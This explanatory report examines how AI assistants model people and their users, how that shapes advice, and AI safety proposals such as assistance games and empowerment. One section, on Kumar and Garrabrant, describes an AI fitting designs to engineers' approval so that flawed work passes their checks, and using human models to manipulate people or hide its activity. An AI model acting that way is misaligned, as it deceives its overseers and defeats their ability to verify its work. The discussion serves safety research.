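# Human self-enhancement with AI and the influence of the AI's model of human nature and culture

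## What it means to enhance one's own thinking with AI

Human self-enhancement with AI means using artificial intelligence to extend one's own abilities, for example to write better, reason through a problem, reach a decision or carry out a plan that would otherwise take more skill or time than one has. An assistant here is any AI system that a person uses to help them think, write, decide or act. The most familiar are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which reply in ordinary language to what the user types or says. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word.

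Philosophers of human enhancement traditionally concentrated on drugs and implants, which change the body or brain directly, as Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*. AI assistants mostly change the resources a person can draw on rather than the brain itself. Their usefulness also depends more on assumptions about people than that of most earlier aids. A pocket calculator works equally well for anyone, but a program that drafts a letter of condolence somehow has to get right what grieving people find comforting and what someone in the writer's position would normally say.

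### Forms of self-enhancement

In its early years, people used ChatGPT mainly to draft and edit text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) analysed about a million messages and found that roughly two-thirds of writing requests asked it to work on the user's own text, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it.

People also use assistants to think through decisions. They describe their situation, ask for options or for objections they have missed, and then decide for themselves. When users ask for advice, they want to be told what to do. In practice the two uses overlap, and a conversation that starts with the pros and cons of a job offer can easily end with the user asking whether to take it.

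An agent is an assistant that can take actions as well as answer questions. Its language model sends commands to other software to search, book, buy, send messages or edit files. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a trip states the goal once. The agent then makes dozens of smaller decisions, such as how much money an earlier arrival is worth, and the user may never look at them.

Brain-computer interfaces are the most literal form of enhancing one's thinking with AI. Sensors record brain activity, and AI software decodes it into the movement or words the user intends, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or speak through a synthetic voice. Some speech interfaces also use a language model to fill in probable words. The technology has so far been mainly medical, but some people in the industry want much more from it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written enthusiastically about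 a "merge" of humans and machines and co-founded Merge Labs to bring it about, according to Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute.

### How many people use assistants, and for what

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% reported using chatbots and 24% reported using them daily. In 2024, 33% reported using them, in response to a slightly different question. Searching for information was the most common purpose, at 42% of all adults, and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. One adult in five had turned to a chatbot for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it, while 21% thought they helped their creativity and 11% thought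 they hurt it. These self-reports don't show whether productivity or creativity actually improved.

Worldwide totals are harder to establish. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at more than 1 billion people in *From asking to doing* (2026), and in September 2026 it announced 1.2 billion weekly users. The second number may count some people twice, such as those with two accounts, because OpenAI was counting login credentials and browser cookies at least in 2025, as Radar Digital explains in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

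OpenAI also publishes statistics on what people ask ChatGPT for. Each month a language model sorts a sample of one million consumer messages by topic, and no human reads them. Rijo (2026) found in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that writing had fallen to 21.4% of messages by September 2026. "Practical guidance", which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions, stood at 28.1% and had been the largest category every month since March 2025. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages, down from 51.6% in July 2024. That figure probably understates professional use, because the sample excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026).

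Chatterji and colleagues estimated that daily work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, from 213 million to 716 million, though their share of all messages fell because personal ones grew about eightfold. People often want help with judgement at work. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems made up 21.6% of American work requests in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of creative thinking at 15.6%. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

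Only 1.9% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues sampled concerned relationships and personal reflection. This is compatible with Pew's figure of one adult in ten if many people raise such matters occasionally, because the first figure is a share of messages and the second a share of people. Delegation is the biggest gap in the data. OpenAI's nearest category, "doing", covers requests to produce something or perform a task, so it does not separate correcting an email from anything an agent might decide for the user. OpenAI reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT this way at work as outside it.

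Chatterji and colleagues distinguish practical guidance from information by whether the answer should depend on who is asking. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, whereas a training plan is practical guidance because it has to suit one runner's goals and fitness. Practical guidance is the most common use of the most popular chatbot, and by this definition, a good answer requires some understanding of the person asking.

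### Whether a tool can be part of the mind

Whether using AI improves a person's thinking or only their results depends partly on where the mind ends. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that it can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook, carries it everywhere and consults it as other people consult their memories. On their view, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, it should count as part of his mind just as memory does.

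As Nyholm summarises their conditions, a person and an object form a "coupled" system when both play an active causal part, when together they guide behaviour as a mind ordinarily does, and when removing the object makes the whole less capable. For the object to count as part of the mind, it must also be constantly and reliably present, its contents must be easy to access, and the person must be disposed to endorse them automatically. The philosopher Neil Levy argued that if the mind extends into the environment, changing someone's surroundings does not differ in principle from changing their brain, provided that the effect on their thinking is the same. A notebook that improved someone's thinking in the same way as a drug would then be just as much an enhancement.

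Chatbots don't fit this account well. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that the more independently a system operates, the less sense it makes to call it an extension of its user's mind. Chalmers has raised the same doubt about ChatGPT, which can produce an essay from one line of instruction. Vold's argument leaves room for systems that need continual input from the user. Someone who debates each paragraph of a draft with an assistant would have a better claim to an extended mind than someone who pastes in an exam question and hands in the result.

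Nyholm describes the second kind of user differently. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee placed the stones for it. Nyholm imagines a version in which the employee barely knows the rules and gets each move through a hidden earpiece. To anyone watching, he would seem to be one of the strongest players alive. He resembles the man in John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, who follows an instruction book to produce replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Nyholm suggests that such a person has gained a sort of artificial intelligence, in that he behaves as if he were cleverer while his own abilities stay the same.

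AI can extend a person's mind, or it can only let them behave more intelligently. Nyholm prefers to tell the two apart by asking whether the person deserves credit. We usually praise people for effort, talent or sacrifice, and a Go player who relays a program's moves from an earpiece needs very little of any of them. Checking whether the person does worse without the tool would not separate the two cases, since Otto would do worse without his notebook and the Go player would do worse without the program. For this report, it may be more useful to ask whether the person could have recognised a bad suggestion. The Go player could not, and so would play the program's mistakes too.

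### Why an assistant is not a notebook

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "cognitive disadvantage", and compared them to himself without his contact lenses. Boyd, who quotes the remark, asks whether taking off such glasses would always be a loss. The comparison also leaves out that an assistant in the glasses selects what to mention and how to put it, whereas a contact lens sharpens whatever its wearer looks at.

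The same goes for Otto's notebook, which returns what Otto wrote. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, point out that earlier tools took over functions such as memory or calculation, whereas current systems explain, compare alternatives and recommend actions, which directs attention and frames choices. They still think AI should count as part of the self, and conclude that designers should build in limits and habits of checking on the human side as well. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, discuss AI as a "System 0", a layer of processing outside the person whose outputs people may accept before applying much quick intuition or slow reasoning to them. They warn that this leaves thinking open to manipulation through developers' design choices. Both papers offer arguments and concerns rather than measurements,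 so they show that such influence is possible but give little indication of how large it is.

One of Clark and Chalmers's conditions is that a person automatically endorses what the external resource provides. This is harmless enough for Otto, who is trusting his own notes. But a user whose AI assistant fully met the conditions would have stopped checking it, and would be accepting another party's selection unexamined. That comes close to what researchers call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. It is usually contrasted with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a defined mental task to a tool and keeps control of the reasoning.

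It is fair to reply that teachers, newspapers and friends also select and frame what they tell us, and that nobody thinks taking a friend's advice in itself means giving up one's own thinking. Boyd makes a related concession with a comparison to an electric bicycle, which can carry its rider farther or let the rider coast. I find the reply insufficient only because of scale. A friend advises a handful of people, while one company's assistant can repeat the same mistaken assumption to hundreds of millions.

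### What an assistant assumes about people

An assistant's selections come largely from its training. Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for each word that might come next. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust the model's billions of numerical weights so that it predicts text well. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. A second stage, post-training, steers it towards good answers. Much of this stage is preference training, which adjusts the model to produce answers that score highly with human raters or with a model trained on their ratings. The scoring rule is a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions and which researchers use to represent what a person wants or what an AI should achieve.

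Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to turn down a promotion so that she can live near her ageing father. Her values are the things she considers worth pursuing or protecting, here her career and her family, and she may not yet know how she ranks them. The people around her have norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave in a given situation, including what a grown child owes a parent. To give a useful answer, the assistant has to assume something about both her values and these norms. Its model of people is what it has learned or assumed about how humans in general behave, what they want and which norms their cultures hold. Its user model is what it has stored or inferred about her, perhaps from last month's conversations or how she phrased the question. If the assistant's model of people includes the assumption that ambition is the normal priority, it may present the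 move home as a sacrifice that needs justifying, and she may start to see it that way herself.

Nyholm takes intelligence to be a set of capacities that help people understand the world, achieve their goals and live by their values. By that standard, an AI assistant enhances a person's thinking if it helps them act on their values. But if it also changes those values, it changes the standard by which they would judge its help. So the question is how far an assistant that relies on a model of people shapes the people it helps to fit that model.

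## How an assistant acquires a model of people and of its user

An assistant has assumptions about people before its user types anything. These come from the text the language model was trained on, raters' choices, and rules the developer wrote. The assistant then adjusts them to the individual user, based on what the user writes and what the software has stored about that user.

### Text written by people

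Pre-training gives a language model knowledge of people as a by-product of learning to predict text. The next line of a tenant's letter to a landlord, for example, is easier to predict if you know how tenants usually complain, what landlords owe them and whether this tenant is timid or furious. Training lowers the average value of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next, and learning any pattern in human behaviour that makes the next word more predictable lowers it further. The model therefore learns facts about behaviour, such as how people tend to react to bad news, and also norms, because people often praise, scold and excuse one another in writing.

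The model also learns to guess who is writing. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic information about essay writers from their text alone. GPT-3.5 had also gone through post-training, but the skill more likely comes from pre-training, since a good guess about the author improves nearly every later prediction.

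Nobody decides the content of this source as a whole. Millions of people wrote the text for other purposes, and the developer chooses what to collect and what to filter out.

### Raters and the average of their choices

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r, so that differences in score reproduce the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparisons:

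$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 in favour of A gives 90%.

For the woman deciding between a promotion and a move to be near her ageing father, answer A recommends the promotion and answer B recommends the move. Suppose 60 of 100 raters come from a group whose members choose A nine times in ten, and 40 from a group whose members choose it one time in ten. Then 54 + 4 = 58 raters choose A. If the reward model is trained without information about who chose what, its best fit is a gap of ln(58/42), or about 0.32, between the scores of A and B. This is a mild preference for the promotion, which hardly any rater holds, since the gap is about +2.2 in one group and −2.2 in the other. If the groups were the same size, the fitted gap would be zero, as if every rater had found the two answers equally good.

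The next stage of training can enlarge a small gap between two answers' scores. The developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, the best solution multiplies the earlier odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and β is 0.1, the odds become about 25 to 1, so the assistant recommends the promotion 96% of the time even though only 58% of raters preferred it. A real assistant would probably discuss both options but treat the promotion as the sensible default. If the two groups of raters swapped sizes, 42 raters would choose A and the assistant would favour B. The people who recruit the raters and write their instructions therefore influence the advice.

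*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption that everyone's preferences are the same. Its method trains a model to write a short summary of each user, and the reward model uses the summary to score answers. In the example, if the summary showed which group the woman resembled, the reward model could recover both large gaps instead of the small one. The advice she received would also depend on how well the summary described her.

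### The developer's written principles

Developers also write down how an assistant should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, and both include guidance on respecting users' autonomy. Developers can use such documents directly in training. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings.

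Written principles contribute norms, and a few employees decide what they say. One sentence can settle thousands of comparisons between responses. Outsiders can at least read a published principle and argue with it, which they can't do with the pooled choices of anonymous raters. But a principle rarely settles a case by itself. If one told the assistant to take family obligations seriously, the model would still have to draw on pre-training and the raters' choices to work out what a daughter owes her father.

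### Conversation, memory and profiles

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while someone uses it. It can still adapt to the user because its input for each reply includes the whole conversation so far. If a user mentions that her brother lives abroad, every later answer in the conversation can take that into account.

Memory extends this across conversations. The software saves notes about the user and puts them, or a pointer to them, into later inputs. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes the email address of the user's account in the model's input and accumulates facts about the user in memory files. An agent may also come across the user's name in settings or personal files. If the user is well known, a name is enough for the model to draw on what it learned about them in pre-training.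 When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a name and professional background and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61–71% of the famous people they tried.

A profile goes beyond what the user has said, and it can consist of numbers instead of words. The system in *VISTA* (2026) estimates a person's values from a few survey answers and represents them as a list of numbers. A second network converts the list into a vector, which the system adds to the language model's internal state partway through its computation. This changes the model's answers even though the prompt contains nothing about the person. The researchers chose the best point to add the vector by comparing the effect of each respondent's own vector with that of vectors shuffled among respondents, so that they counted only changes specific to the person.

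*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the user model that a system retains from the state it assembles for a particular request. Requests for a restaurant and a flight can draw on different parts of the same user model, and the assembled state may contain conclusions that appear in none of the original records. The user sees only the answer or action. Although the user provides the information about their tastes and circumstances, the software determines what to keep and what to conclude from it.

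### Whether the language model represents its user

It is easier to find an assistant's saved notes about a user than to tell whether the language model itself builds a representation of the user during a conversation or merely responds to one word after another. If it does build one, developers could in principle show it to the user and let the user correct it.

Researchers use probes to look for a language model's impression of its user. At each layer, the model produces several thousand numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict a label, such as whether the user is over 64. Researchers fit the weights on conversations whose labels they know and then test the probe on others.

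In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, Meta's chatbot model. The probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The team also built a dashboard that displayed these estimates beside the chat and let people change them. Changing an estimate altered the model's activations and so its replies. Participants in a user study appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them spot biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports similar user models in several chatbots whose weights are public.

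The accuracies are weak evidence, because a simple classifier did about as well as the probes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained it on the same conversations using only counts of short word and letter sequences and no language model. In the table, "reading" probes are applied after a prompt with a question for the model about the user, and "control" probes, which the dashboard used to change replies, are applied at the end of the user's message.

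| Attribute | Most common answer | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The problem is that Chen's team had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute, so the wording of the conversations was designed to reveal it. Some of the clues were unrelated to the attribute itself. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 plays a role.

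As Garg points out, none of this is evidence against a user model. A language model with a detailed impression of its user would also have produced scores near 0.98. These conversations are so easy that they can't distinguish such a model from one with no impression of its user.

### Evidence from later experiments

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, had already criticised the role-played data for mixing what users said about themselves with stereotypes about them. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and trained their probes only on introductions, in which the user might give their age as 16, for example, or give no personal details. They then applied the probes to conversations in which the user never stated an identity but mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or traits stereotypically linked to a group.

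In Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, against 7.4% of those with neutral ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero on neutral topics to 24.6% on stereotypically Asian ones. The association must come from the language model, because a word-counting classifier trained on sentences like "I am Asian" could hardly have linked miso soup to Asian users. This answers much of Garg's objection, although it shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

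To find out whether a model uses such information, researchers have to change its activations and see how its answers change. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this with the weights of their probes. When a user had stated one identity and then discussed topics associated with another, pushing the activations towards the stated identity worked well. When a user had stated no identity, pushing them towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Replacing a model's inference about a user therefore seems easier than removing it.

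*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared pairs of conversations that matched except for cues to race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with the same request for five films. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues associated with white users changed them in none. A larger distance between a model's activations for the two conversations generally went with a larger change in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87, though the relationship was weak where the films did not change. Removing the relevant direction from the activations could suppress the effect, often better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping.

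This is causal evidence, but it doesn't establish that the model represents anything about the person. Someone who has been chatting about Kwanzaa may get films about Black families just because of the topic, and film recommendations make it hard to tell whether the model is responding to the topic or to the person.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. After each conversation, they gave the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income or education, and recorded the probability of each option. They then compressed the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and added these to a second copy of the model. This copy received the question but not the conversation, so the 128 numbers were its only source of information about the user. They trained only the compression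 and the method of adding the numbers, to make the second copy's answers match the first's as closely as possible.

The researchers could then edit the numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit aimed at one attribute switched the model's answer about it in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for an edit of the same size to the original activations and 13% for a random one. In open-ended tasks, edits changed the protagonist of a story and the choice of a film while the prompt stayed the same. However, the edits were imprecise and also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. The 78% figure also applies only to the kind of question that the numbers were trained to answer, and for ordinary advice there are only illustrations. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that these models only react to words, since the copy never saw the user's words.

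When the compressed numbers contain little that is specific to a user, they describe a default one. In all three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, this was a middle-income European man with no political leaning and no strong emotions, though the models' confidence was high only for his lack of harmful intent. The team also found that, on a measure that weights every category equally, probes trained on explicit statements of identity scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. The percentages from Neplenbroek's templates may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

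All these models are small by current standards. Outsiders usually can't inspect the activations of larger models, but there is behavioural evidence about them. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, choosing tasks where the user's identity was irrelevant to the answer. The average effects were small. When the user was a prominent figure in AI, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower than for members of the general public. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points lower. Her name lowered the stated confidence of 22 out of 24 models from six families. Because the study concentrates on people whom the models recognise, it provides little evidence about how much an ordinary user's profile matters.

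A user would have had trouble noticing any of this, since Claude's visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. Asking outright may not help either. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' tests, when users who had not stated an identity asked a model about their own gender or race, it named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, even where the probes showed a strong effect. Tools like Chen's dashboard remain rare. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) found that most interfaces to the inside of a model serve expert auditors, and it lists a tool for inspecting one's own user model among its speculative designs. Deleting a saved memory removes only the note, and the model may draw the same conclusion again from the user's next few messages.

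## How much an assistant must know about people to be useful

An assistant can learn a good deal about its user that the task doesn't require. Other knowledge of people is much harder to do without, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much of it an AI should have. The proposal at one extreme is to build powerful systems that do not model humans at all.

### The case for caution

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to put more effort into AI that works without human models. They used "human models" to mean anything an AI learns about human preferences, judgement or behaviour, which includes both a model of people in general and a user model. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad abilities at least equal to a person's, but much of their argument also applies to weaker assistants.

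Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking an AI's work. Suppose a new city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers first test the AI on data from an invented city, and then on stranger data to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Each time it produces a sensible-looking design, with supporting arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers' confidence should depend on whether the AI modelled humans. If it has a model of transport but not of the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to the engineers' approval, which is all these tests measure.

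Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the designs they approve are good. If the AI's knowledge of their judgement raises the approval rate for bad designs to 60%, only 60% of approved designs are good, even though the engineers make the same checks. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows. They acknowledge that avoiding human models would reduce the problem but not remove it. Engineers who reject and debug every version that looks bad still select for versions that fool them, though more weakly.

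A second worry is that the ability to model people also helps in manipulating them. A good psychological model would make it easier for an AI to hide its activity or talk someone into something, and a system that predicts how a reader will react needs only a small change to pick the words that get that reaction. This overlap also makes misuse hard to detect. An inspector might be able to confirm that a system for designing proteins never represents people, but it is much harder to confirm that one that constantly represents them does so only for permitted purposes.

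The third worry is that bugs do more harm in a system that models what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a programming error that reverses the sign of an AI's objective. An AI built to satisfy human preferences would then work to frustrate them, so the error would be less harmful in an AI built to solve abstract puzzles. An AI that accurately represents what people value also gives outsiders something to threaten.

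### What avoiding human models would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that these arguments are conclusive, and they list several difficulties. First, an AI that proves theorems or builds materials atom by atom might need no model of people, but someone would still have to work out how to use it to get a better future. Second, human models are hard to keep out. A transit system is for humans, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever set it. Third, people ask for things vaguely. Written specifications nearly always leave out something that people care about, and nobody knows how to automatically turn a vague request into a correct task without modelling the person who made it.

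Critics of the proposal think the loss of usefulness would be even greater. The information needed to pick out the behaviour a person wants can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining possibilities, so choosing one reply out of a million takes about 20. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" supplies only a few. Most of the rest have to come from knowledge of what people want, so an AI without that knowledge will be less useful, however clever it is. Developers who withheld this knowledge from their AIs would lose out to those who didn't, unless all developers agreed to withhold it or one of them was far ahead.

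Avoiding human models would also rule out some forms of oversight. When people correct an AI's reasoning, they teach it about themselves, so a developer who wanted to prevent this would have to judge only the AI's results. This is a trade-off for an AI that works on physics, because those corrections might be its main source of knowledge about people. Judging only results would make little difference for a marketing AI, which learns about people from the task itself.

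Whether an AI needs to know about people therefore depends largely on its task, and personal assistants fairly clearly do, since letters, advice and decisions at work have more in common with marketing than with physics. Kumar and Garrabrant also note that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video, and chatbots are first trained on human text. It is still unclear how much an assistant has to work out about the individual it is helping, and two technical approaches lead to opposite conclusions.

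### Inferring what the person wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the person's goal, which at first only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the standard version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. The robot starts with a probability $b(\theta)$ for each possibility and revises it whenever the human acts:

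$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$$

The last term is the probability that someone who wants $\theta$ would take this action in this situation. The robot then does whatever has the best expected result for the human, including any later benefit from learning more. Because the robot is uncertain, it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

The term $\pi_H$ is a model of people, and the robot's conclusions depend heavily on it. In one of the paper's examples, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her, between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ were 0.51 and she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. From that choice, a robot that began with no idea of $\theta$ would conclude only that it was above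 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, for a total reward of 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 4.1 more to her than the 90 paperclips, and the total rises to 51.

She therefore does best to make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people act as if it weren't there will take one of each to mean that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, whereas a robot that expects to be taught will infer only that $\theta$ is somewhere in that range. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that, in general, what a robot learns from an action depends on its model of the human's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The same is true of the woman who asks whether to turn down a promotion to live near her father. Her question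 could express real doubt or a wish for reassurance, and an assistant can judge which only if it has some idea of when people ask such things.

In a narrow setting, a modest amount of data about people can be enough. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ structures. The training required a simulated player, so they compared eight candidates with recordings of five people. Candidates that only pursued the goal built much too fast. One finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Candidates that only imitated the recorded moves were too slow. The one that predicted those moves best had finished 41% after ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. The team chose a candidate that combined imitation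 with planning, which reached 75%.

Real players rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

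However, each player had the plan of the house before starting. An assistance game treats $\theta$ as fixed, but the woman with the job offer may be making up her mind as she types. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the approach requires a true utility function that the AI can identify, even though human goals change and the same behaviour often fits several goals. If an assistant took her first few remarks as evidence of a settled preference, it could end up determining what she prefers.

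### Keeping the person's options open

The other approach is to help people without inferring their goals, by increasing how much their actions determine what happens next. Researchers call this quantity empowerment. In the information-theoretic sense, it is the mutual information between a person's actions $A$ and later states of the world $S$:

$$I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

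The fraction compares the probability of an outcome after a particular action with its overall probability. If someone picks at random from four doors that lead to four different rooms, their information-theoretic empowerment is 2 bits. If two doors lead to one room and two to another, it is 1 bit, and if all four open onto the same corridor, it is zero. An assistant can raise this empowerment by unlocking doors, without knowing which room the person wants.

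The original 2005 definition uses the highest value that any way of choosing actions could achieve. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead use the person's actual behaviour, which is easier to estimate, and add up the values over time. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, this total sets a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes, and the experiments used only simulated humans.

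People's real goals are not spread evenly, and people often want things that reduce their options. As Myers and colleagues point out, a family that has a child can no longer travel as freely, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children. The woman with the ageing father would close off much of her career by moving home. An assistant that only counted her options would probably favour the promotion, without considering what she cares about.

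Heitzig and Potham propose a measure of power based on goals instead of states. Someone who can choose between $k$ goals and be sure of achieving any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, and goals they might not achieve count for less. The AI doesn't form beliefs about which goals the person has. But it still needs a model of how people behave given each possible goal, including the mistakes they make and the norms they expect others to follow, and this requires considerable knowledge of people in general.

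### Completing the predictable and stopping at a choice

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. It prepares each training example as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model go through the text after the cut, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiply together the probabilities that it assigns to the tokens.
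3. Keep the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold, $2^{-\eta}$.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch after the cut and then stop.

The simulations used $\eta = 0.32$, which sets the threshold at 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 97% and 40%, the product is 90% after the third and 36% after the fourth, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The study with real programmers used $\eta = 4$, which sets the threshold at about 6%, so the assistant would have written the fourth token too. The developer's choice of $\eta$ therefore affects what counts as a real choice.

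The justification is that the mutual information between what a programmer types next and how the program turns out cannot exceed the entropy, or unpredictability, of what they type next. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence in this sense, and they lose little by letting the assistant write it. Unpredictable text doesn't necessarily give them much influence, since a variable's name can be hard to predict and have no effect on how the program turns out.

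Eighteen programmers each tried Empower on one of two Python problems. They worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes each with Empower and a comparison assistant, in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was in use. The comparison assistant was the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, without the training and with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Comparison |
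|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per programmer | 208 | 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 programmers, 14 (78%) preferred Empower (p = 0.015), which made 38% fewer suggestions and had a 31% higher acceptance rate. If each programmer had chosen by tossing a coin, the probability of at least 14 choosing Empower would be 0.015, or 0.03 if equally lopsided results in the other direction are counted. Only 61% found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.240). The programmers apparently preferred Empower because it interrupted them less. But its suggestions were also about half as long, so the study can't show whether the choice of where to stop mattered or only the shorter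 length.

Brevity alone doesn't explain Empower's advantage, because in simulations it also beat assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It solved 17.6% of them with the Empower version of Llama 3.1 8B, 6.2% with a version trained on 10-token completions, and 7.0% with one trained on 20-token completions. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192%. In its full results, across six pairings of an assistant with a simulated programmer, the improvement over the 20-token version ranges from 31% to 191% and averages about 107%, which is still large.

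### Whether this avoids a model of people

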